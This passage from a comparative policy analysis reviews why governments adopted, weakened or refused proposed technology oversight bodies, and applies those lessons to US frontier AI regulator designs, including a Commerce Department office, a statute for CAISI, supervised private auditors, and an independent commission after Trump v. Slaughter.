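Changes of government explain some closures and dropped plans. New Zealand's National government, elected in 2008, closed the Bioethics Council within five months of taking office, and the coalition elected in 2023 dropped plans for a platform regulator. But Britain's Conservatives created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and later, while still in office, turned it into a team inside a department. Canada's Conservative government appointed the fertility agency's first board and later closed the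 agency. Ireland's commissioner and Britain's embryo authority both survived changes of government.

Being attached to a bill already likely to pass helped the American civil liberties board in 2004. This is not essential, since Britain created its embryo authority and its data protection regulator through bills written for the purpose. It also doesn't guarantee adoption. In 2025 the US Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opponents of a body can use the same method, as Canada did when it closed its fertility agency through its 2012 budget bill.

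Jolley points out that ministers can be wary of using even the House of Lords' procedure for uncontroversial Law Commission bills, because a dull bill's scope might let members propose controversial amendments. A bill to establish a new regulator would be even more open to such amendments.

Constitutional limits stopped Canada's federal agency from licensing clinics, but the ministry had already failed to write the necessary regulations before any court ruled against it. EU case law on agencies' discretion is a weaker explanation for the refusal of a robotics agency in 2017, because that agency would mainly have given expert advice, which the case law hardly affects. Britain has no comparable limits on Parliament, yet its governments still refused the AI commission and the Digital Authority.

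### Why new bodies start out weak

Six of the nine bodies that governments created were weaker than their proposers wanted. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that such weakness is normal and largely deliberate. He wrote in a 1989 chapter that American bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes). In his account, the people who want an agency rarely have enough votes to get their way, so opponents can demand features that hamper it. Supporters also fear that the other side will one day run the agency, so they write detailed rules to restrict its future leaders, which makes it less flexible for everyone.

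In *Flawed by Design*, Zegart traces the weaknesses of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council to the way the United States designed them. She blames frequent elections, the separation of powers, majority rule and political compromise, which in her view also give Congress little incentive to build an effective foreign policy system.

The American privacy cases fit this account well. Ervin's side accepted a much weaker body in the final negotiations, and the civil liberties board created in 2004 was initially under the president's control.

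The theory needs changing for the parliamentary countries. Margaret Thatcher's government had a majority in 1984 and did not need to bargain with supporters of a strong data protection authority. It created a single Registrar with a small staff because ministers wanted one. Ministers in Australia and New Zealand similarly chose advisers that they could fund, appoint and close. These bodies were weak because of their sponsors, who would have to pay for them and listen to their criticism. Moe's general point that an agency's designers have aims other than making it work still holds, but Zegart's list of American institutions cannot explain a weak regulator in London or Wellington.

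Compromise can also produce a strong body when neither side would gain from a weak one. In 1990, supporters of embryo research wanted a licensing authority because it would protect their work, and opponents had good reason to want strict control of any research that Parliament allowed.

Bodies that started weak did not always stay weak. Britain's data protection regulator began with a tiny staff and no power to fine, and can now impose very large penalties. Congress rebuilt the civil liberties board as an independent agency in 2007, but in 2012 Glenn Hastedt, one of the reviewers in the roundtable on Tama's book, still called it "virtually invisible" under both Presidents Bush and Obama. He suspected that reorganisations are much harder to carry out than changes to budgets or personnel, and that studies of commissions should count them separately. A separate count would have been useful here,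 since legislators in the United States, Australia and New Zealand repeatedly changed the rules an inquiry had criticised without creating the institution it had proposed.

### Whether the recommendations made a difference

When a government creates a body that an inquiry proposed, the inquiry may not be the cause. Gregory Inwood and Carolyn Johns edited a 2014 comparison of ten Canadian commissions of inquiry. According to a 2016 essay by the Mowat Centre, a Toronto think tank, the outcomes ranged from "transformative and direct" change to "marginal and limited" effects, with no simple relationship between commissions and policy. The essay adds that cause is hard to establish because a government that appoints a commission may already be moving towards reform.

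Tama relied partly on interviews with insiders to judge whether a commission's report had caused a reform. One strong example was an FBI reorganisation that followed a 2005 commission on intelligence failures. The bureau's director had opposed the change, and officials said it happened only because of the report. Loch Johnson, who reviewed Tama's book, warned that ratings of a commission's influence can be debatable. People who served on a commission also have some reason to think it mattered. Nobody has done comparable interviews across the sixteen technology proposals.

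Several governments have created technology bodies without a recommendation. Australia's online safety office came from an election promise, California's privacy agency from a ballot measure, and the British and American AI institutes from executive decisions. An inquiry is unnecessary when a minister, or in California a wealthy campaigner, already wants the body. Inquiries probably have the most influence when ministers are undecided and need a workable design. Warnock's committee gave Parliament such a design, a licensing scheme that could work whichever way members voted on embryo research.

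How an inquiry ranks its own proposals may also matter. Erik Dahl, a third reviewer, suggested that commissions do better when they can reduce their advice to a few ideas the public can remember. He pointed to a former commissioner in Tama's book who said his panel had lacked one big recommendation. Warnock's committee put the authority it proposed ahead of all its other recommendations, while the American privacy commission's independent entity was one proposal among many on other subjects. Australia's inquiry also made its Human Genetics Commission the central proposal, but ministers chose a committee instead.

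Advocacy after the report is easier to link to adoption. The 9/11 Commission's members used private money to keep campaigning after the commission formally ended. British embryo researchers formed a group, separate from Warnock's committee, that lobbied MPs for years. Most of the other bodies that made recommendations had disbanded or moved on to their next subject by the time ministers replied.

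Stark and Yates argue in *Public Inquiries and Policy Design* that inquiries shape public debate and give activists something to refer to even when governments do not carry out their recommendations. Ireland's children's ombudsman cited the Law Reform Commission's 2016 proposal three years later, when ministers were consulting on a new law. This influence is real but hard to measure, and people could cite it to call almost any failed report a partial success.

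Research on inquiries offers limited help in explaining why some proposals were adopted and others neglected. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 studies from several fields and found the knowledge fragmented. The review concentrated on inquiries into disasters and misconduct and excluded those about policy reform, which account for most proposals for new regulators.

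### When refusal was a mistake

In several cases, existing bodies did much of the work proposed for a new one, so a rejected proposal is not necessarily a lost opportunity. Britain's regulators set up a forum that coordinates them at little cost, although it cannot direct them. The European Commission can now demand information from AI developers and fine them, which goes well beyond the expert advice that the European Parliament's proposed agency would have given. New Zealand's media companies kept their separate complaints bodies, and there is little evidence that the lack of a single body harmed the public.

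New Zealand's court orders against online abuse are a more doubtful substitute for the quick, cheap tribunal the Law Commission proposed. Judging this fairly would require figures on how long applications take, how often they succeed, and how their cost compares with what a small tribunal would have cost.

In other cases, nobody did the work that the proposed body would have done. After New Zealand refused to create a biotechnology commissioner, no independent official audited the agencies responsible for genetic modification. Australia never set up the body that would have vetted genetic tests for insurers, and Parliament did not ban insurers from using the tests until 2026. The ban may protect customers better than supervision would have, but for most of the time before it, people applying for insurance had neither protection.

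The American case provides the best evidence that rejecting a proposed oversight body did harm. The Privacy Protection Study Commission had already documented weak supervision of federal agencies, and the budget office remained responsible for that supervision. But a privacy board might also have been timid or underfunded, as the civil liberties board was in its early years, so the extent of the harm is uncertain.

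The case for a new body was strongest where the inquiry wanted an independent check on the government itself. Each time, ministers or legislators left the work with an institution poorly placed to do it. The American budget office, New Zealand's science ministry and Britain's Home Office all had a stake in the activities the new body was meant to check. Existing institutions were much better at coordinating regulators or handling complaints, because doing that work well did not require them to criticise the government they belonged to.

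Governments also created new bodies that achieved little, and Canada's fertility agency is the clearest example. Rejecting the agency in 2004 would have saved its budget and left clinics in much the same position, unless the rejection had pushed the provinces to act sooner. Comparing patients' results in Canada and Britain would give only a rough idea of what federal licensing could have achieved, because the two health systems differ in so many ways.

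## What the record implies for current frontier AI proposals

The sixteen earlier cases are too few to estimate the odds for any AI bill, but they show whether particular designs tend to fail before or after becoming law. Most frontier AI proposals use one of four designs, all of which American politicians have proposed.

| Design | Current example | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Office inside a department | The Commerce Department regulator in the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills | Australia's online safety commissioner, 2015 |
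| Statute for the existing testing centre | The House bill to write CAISI into law | Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2017 |
| Private auditors under public supervision | The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills | NetSafe's role in New Zealand, 2015 |
| Independent commission | Ro Khanna's call for an independent agency | The US Federal Privacy Board, proposed in 1974 |

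### An office inside a department

Australia's online safety commissioner started small inside the media regulator, and Parliament kept adding to the job. An AI office in the Commerce Department could grow the same way. But the media regulator could not tell the Australian commissioner how to use her powers, while a Commerce Secretary could overrule the head of an AI office.

Sponsors of the AI bills should worry about what happened to Canada's fertility agency. The health ministry never wrote the rules the agency needed for licensing, and the AI bills also depend on rules that officials would write later. Canadian clinics had little reason to press for the rules. In Britain, by contrast, researchers needed licences from a fixed date, so they wanted the regulator to be ready by then.

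A ban on unapproved releases from a fixed date would give AI developers a similar reason to want the regulator staffed on time. The MONITOR Act comes closest to such a ban. But if the department missed the date, Congress would soon come under pressure to postpone the ban.

### A statute for the testing centre

Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation never got the statutory footing that ministers had promised, and it ended as a team inside a department. CAISI also lacks a statutory footing, so the Commerce Department could close it without asking Congress.

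Writing CAISI into law should be the easiest of the four designs to adopt, since it imposes no requirements on companies and a House committee approved it unanimously. But similar bills won agreement in committee and still did not get a vote in the full House in 2024. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

A statute would do more to keep CAISI open than to keep it useful. The bodies that governments closed either had no powers over outsiders or never used them, so nobody lost much when they closed. Congress could reduce the risk of closure by giving CAISI at least one task that companies need, such as approving auditors or setting the tests that auditors run. It would also have to provide the money, because a centre that approves auditors on $10 million a year could become a bottleneck.

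### Private auditors under public supervision

New Zealand's online abuse scheme relies on a private group, NetSafe, backed by the courts. Ministers readily accepted NetSafe's role because the group already existed. Several private organisations already test AI models, so a law that relied on them could also start quickly. But NetSafe's role has not grown, probably because it had no statutory powers for Parliament to extend.

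The White House has arranged oversight of AI labs without a statute. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline applies to the audits.

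The American audit arrangement resembles Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority, which could not protect embryo researchers from a ban and was replaced by a statutory body after six years. The audits likewise cannot protect a developer from sudden export controls. Australia's life insurers regulated themselves for about as long as the British scheme lasted, but Australia's Parliament ended that with a ban.

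A supervised system must also decide who pays the auditors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and AI companies could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. That rule would stop companies from paying only for favorable results, but a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. A regulator could prevent this by collecting fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself.

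Good audits also achieve little if the government cannot act on them. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If an auditor found careless security but no such risk, the government could not stop the release.

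### An independent commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

An independent AI commission would face the same difficulty as Senator Ervin's proposed privacy board did in 1974. It would be a new institution with its own members and enforcement powers, and Congress has repeatedly refused to create one for privacy. Supporters have usually argued that independence justifies the effort of creating a new institution, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court removed much of the advantage of independence.

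The US Constitution gives executive power to the president. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The court reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not exercise executive power. Congress later gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of agencies.

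President Trump dismissed the trade commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, without alleging any of the permitted causes. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the commission writes binding rules, enforces them in its own proceedings, and sues companies in federal court. The majority held that all three activities are executive, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who do them.

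A commission that licensed AI models or fined developers would do the same things, so a law protecting its members from dismissal would almost certainly fail in court. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the justices upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors, but they relied on the central bank's particular history, which an AI regulator would not share.

The Supreme Court distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. Congress might therefore still be able to protect the members of a body that investigated AI incidents, tested models and published its findings from removal by the president, as long as that body could not make rules or punish anyone. Congress's choice is now roughly between a powerful regulator that the president controls and an independent investigator that cannot compel companies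 to change.

Congress still has ways to make presidential control harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several:

- Require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts.
- Require more than a simple majority for its decisions.
- Make senior appointments subject to the Senate's consent.
- Set procedures that the agency must follow, such as public notice and comment.

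These tools work better against misuse than against neglect. A president who dismissed the other party's members might lose the votes needed to punish a disfavoured company, but would also leave the agency unable to act. Before choosing a quorum rule, Congress would therefore have to decide whether developers could release new models while the agency could not act.

The ruling also makes it riskier for legislators to grant broad powers. In a concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that Congress may need enough votes to override a veto to take powers back later, because presidents will want to keep them. Members who distrust this president or the next have a reason to write more of the standards into the act itself.

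A commission would still be somewhat harder for a president to control than a Commerce Department office, but that is a modest benefit for the cost and delay of creating a new agency. The ruling better supports keeping some enforcement outside the federal executive. A president cannot dismiss a state attorney general or a judge hearing a claim from someone a model has harmed, so overriding state laws would put more of the enforcement under the president's control.

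None of this applies in Britain, where Parliament can still protect a regulator's members as strongly as it likes, as it did with the Data Protection Registrar in 1984.

### Where frontier AI differs from earlier technologies

Several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, are asking for more oversight than the president wants (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Among the earlier cases, only Britain's embryo researchers pushed as hard for licensing, and they feared a ban. The AI bans proposed in Congress are a weaker threat. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the most advanced development until a new department wrote safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, but it is unlikely to pass.

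Export controls are a more credible threat, because the government has already used them. A developer might reasonably prefer a law with published criteria to export controls. It would also prefer a mild law, and Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft could prevent stronger regulation later. The companies' support therefore makes some federal law more likely, but perhaps makes a demanding one less likely.

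A frontier AI regulator would deal with perhaps a dozen developers, while Britain's first data protection registrar had thousands of computer systems to supervise for each employee. The developers could easily pay for their regulator through fees, as British fertility clinics do. That makes oversight more practical than it was for databases or websites. But a regulator that meets the same few companies every week, and competes with them for staff, may come to share their assumptions.

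Treating an issue as a matter of national security makes it easier to pass legislation but harder to make an oversight body independent. Congress passes a defence bill every year, and the most influential American commissions dealt with security after a crisis. But security officials like to keep control, as the Home Office showed when it resisted Lindop's authority. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House AI task force that set the December deadlines. His role suggests that the administration treats frontier AI largely as a security matter, and officials may see an outside regulator as a source of leaks.

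Technology is also changing faster than legislatures usually act. Several earlier bodies took six years to go from report to law, and a delay that long would be much more harmful for frontier AI. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations. He concludes that informal tools, such as industry standards and agency guidance, usually work better for new technologies. But he makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible harms, which may need formal rules at once.

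That exception covers the main concerns about frontier AI. Fast change is a reason not to write detailed technical tests into an act. It also supports having a standing body that can revise the tests, as Australia's genetics inquiry argued in 2003. Fast change is also a reason to start from an existing institution, since a new one would spend its first year or two recruiting.

The executive controls already in use have no close parallel in the earlier cases, and they could make a new body either less or more likely. Officials can say that the job is already being done, which was the usual reason for refusing one. But developers have experienced controls that they cannot predict or appeal, which could lead them to support a new body.

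### The case against a new agency

Opponents of a new AI oversight body want existing regulators to learn about AI themselves, as Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended in 2020. O'Brien (2022), in *Do We Need a New Digital Regulatory Agency in the U.S.?*, cited the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, found that the car's software could not correctly recognise a pedestrian outside a marked crossing, and made recommendations to the road safety regulator. O'Brien doubted that a new digital agency would have done this better, faster or more cheaply, and expected it to create more coordination work for other agencies.

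As in Britain, the argument is persuasive for fields that already have a regulator, but no sector regulator was responsible for the tests that led to the incidents of summer 2026. The transportation board is also a specialised body that Congress set up to investigate a particular kind of accident, so it is a fair model for an AI incident investigator. Such a body might even keep independent members after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

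The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the usual example of what can go wrong with licensing. After 1978 it did not approve the construction of another power reactor until 2012. Critics say that a regulator keeps adding requirements because it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity. The same incentive could lead an AI licensing office to delay useful models. In 2024 Congress told the commission to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

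Regulation was only part of the reason American utilities stopped ordering reactors. Growth in electricity demand slowed, interest rates rose, and builders ran far over budget. Utilities cancelled many reactors that already had construction permits. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress split it up largely because of the conflict between those two roles, and the AI bills would recreate that conflict to some extent in the Commerce Department.

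A licensing law could limit the danger of delay by covering only the most capable models, setting a deadline for each decision and allowing appeals. It would also need a rule for missed deadlines. Automatic approval would let an administration weaken the law by understaffing the office, while automatic refusal would recreate the problem with nuclear licensing. Letting a court decide quickly may be the least bad answer.

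Large companies may also capture the regulator. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians' campaigns. Costly licensing could also keep smaller competitors out. Company influence would still be a danger without a regulator, since the present system consists largely of private negotiations between the White House and six companies, which give outsiders even less chance to object. In the earlier cases, company pressure mainly led to weaker rules, as in California in 2024, and there is little evidence that it produced rules designed to exclude competitors.

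Congress can itself become too close to what it oversees. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee on AI safety modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That committee developed great expertise, but it came to promote nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee would need members willing to be unpopular with the industry.

Some opponents doubt that the government can do the job. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) responds that the Pentagon already stations staff in contractors' factories and that federal examiners work inside large banks and nuclear plants. The framework would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, like the one laboratories use for dangerous germs, and would put independent examiners inside AI companies. The existing programs show that government can supervise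 dangerous work from the inside. They are weaker evidence that it could quickly do the same for AI, because those agencies had decades to develop their methods and there is no agreement yet on how to measure some AI hazards.

### A congressional commission on AI

In October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, proposed that Congress set up a bipartisan commission and give it six months to make its first report. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants it to include senior members of Congress, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. It would consider four subjects:

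- The federal government's role, and the abilities it needs to build.
- The duties of developers and of those who use their systems, and how to enforce them.
- How companies, agencies and allied governments should share information about risks.
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China.

Baird cites two precedents. The 9/11 Commission led quickly to legislation. A commission that reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War is a poor example of speed, because it reported in 1996, more than six years after the Berlin Wall fell.

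The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created through the annual defence act of August 2018, is a better guide than either precedent. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, which included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It first met in March 2019, published an interim report that November and finished in March 2021.

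| Commission's proposal | What happened | Legislative vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A senior steering committee on emerging technology at the Pentagon | Adopted | Defence act for fiscal year 2021 |
| A shared national computing resource for AI researchers | Congress set up a task force to plan it, and a pilot began in 2024 | Defence act for fiscal year 2021 |
| Subsidies and a 40% tax credit for chip factories | Congress provided subsidies and a 25% credit | Defence act for 2021, then the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
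| A National Technology Foundation | Congress created a technology directorate inside the existing National Science Foundation | CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
| A White House technology council under the vice president | Not adopted | None |
| A Digital Service Academy to train government technologists | Not adopted | None |

The commission influenced legislation, although chip companies and worries about China probably did more to secure the subsidies. Its most successful ideas involved money or changes inside an existing department. Congress did not create the new institutions the commission proposed, and gave part of one institution's work to an existing agency. This matches the pattern in the privacy and genetics cases. The computing resource has also moved slowly. Roll Call reported that a House committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 to write it into law, six years after the commission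 first suggested a pilot.

The commission did not propose a regulator for AI companies, so its record is only indirect evidence about how Congress would treat such a proposal. The record does show that it helped to send Congress recommendations while the commission was still working, in time for the next defence bill, and to draft legislative language to go with them. That bill can include provisions on almost any subject. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), for example, includes separate acts on water projects and forests.

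Baird's timetable looks too optimistic. She hoped the work would be ready for the new Congress by spring. The earlier commission needed about seven months to hold its first meeting. If Congress created a new commission in January 2027 and it worked at Baird's pace from the first day, its report would not arrive until summer. Its mandate would also be broad, and Jordan Tama found that commissions with fairly narrow mandates did better.

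The greater danger is that a commission would take the place of a regulator, as the privacy study commission did after 1974. Baird partly guards against this by asking for embedded independent reviewers and government safety reviews right away. Congress could go further by creating the commission in the same act that gives a regulator its first powers.

Members of Congress have already drafted three detailed bills, so a commission would add most by helping them resolve their disagreements about state laws, who should test models and how far the president should control the regulator. A commission limited to these disagreements could report in time for the autumn 2027 defence bill. It might also help Republicans support something that Democrats drafted first.

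### What would raise or lower the chances

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. They will be able to hold hearings and bring AI bills to a vote, but President Trump can veto the bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A sponsor inside the administration would therefore matter more than the new majority. Strong public support is a less reliable sign that a proposal will be adopted. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but people can agree on guardrails without agreeing on who should enforce them.

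Several events would improve the prospects of an American oversight body:

- The White House or a senior Republican senator endorses one of the bills.
- Sponsors attach the CAISI bill to the defence bill or another measure that is very likely to pass.
- A court limits the use of export controls on AI models, so that the administration needs a new law to keep its current influence.
- States adopt safety standards that conflict, which would give companies a stronger reason to want one federal regulator.

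A serious accident would probably help too. Crises have mostly strengthened existing bodies, so an accident would do more for CAISI or a Commerce Department office than for an independent commission.

Other events would make adoption less likely. The first audits might find nothing alarming, and politicians could then treat the voluntary system as sufficient. The parties might return to fighting over state laws, a dispute that helped to stop privacy legislation in 2022 and 2024. Developers might unite behind a weak bill, or Congress might appoint a commission and stop work on everything else until it reported.

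In Britain, the prospects for mandatory testing depend heavily on what companies do in the European Union. Ministers have rejected such testing partly because they fear losing access to new models. If the European Commission uses its powers against a leading developer and the company keeps releasing its models there, that argument will be much weaker. If the company withholds them, ministers will have a better reason to wait.
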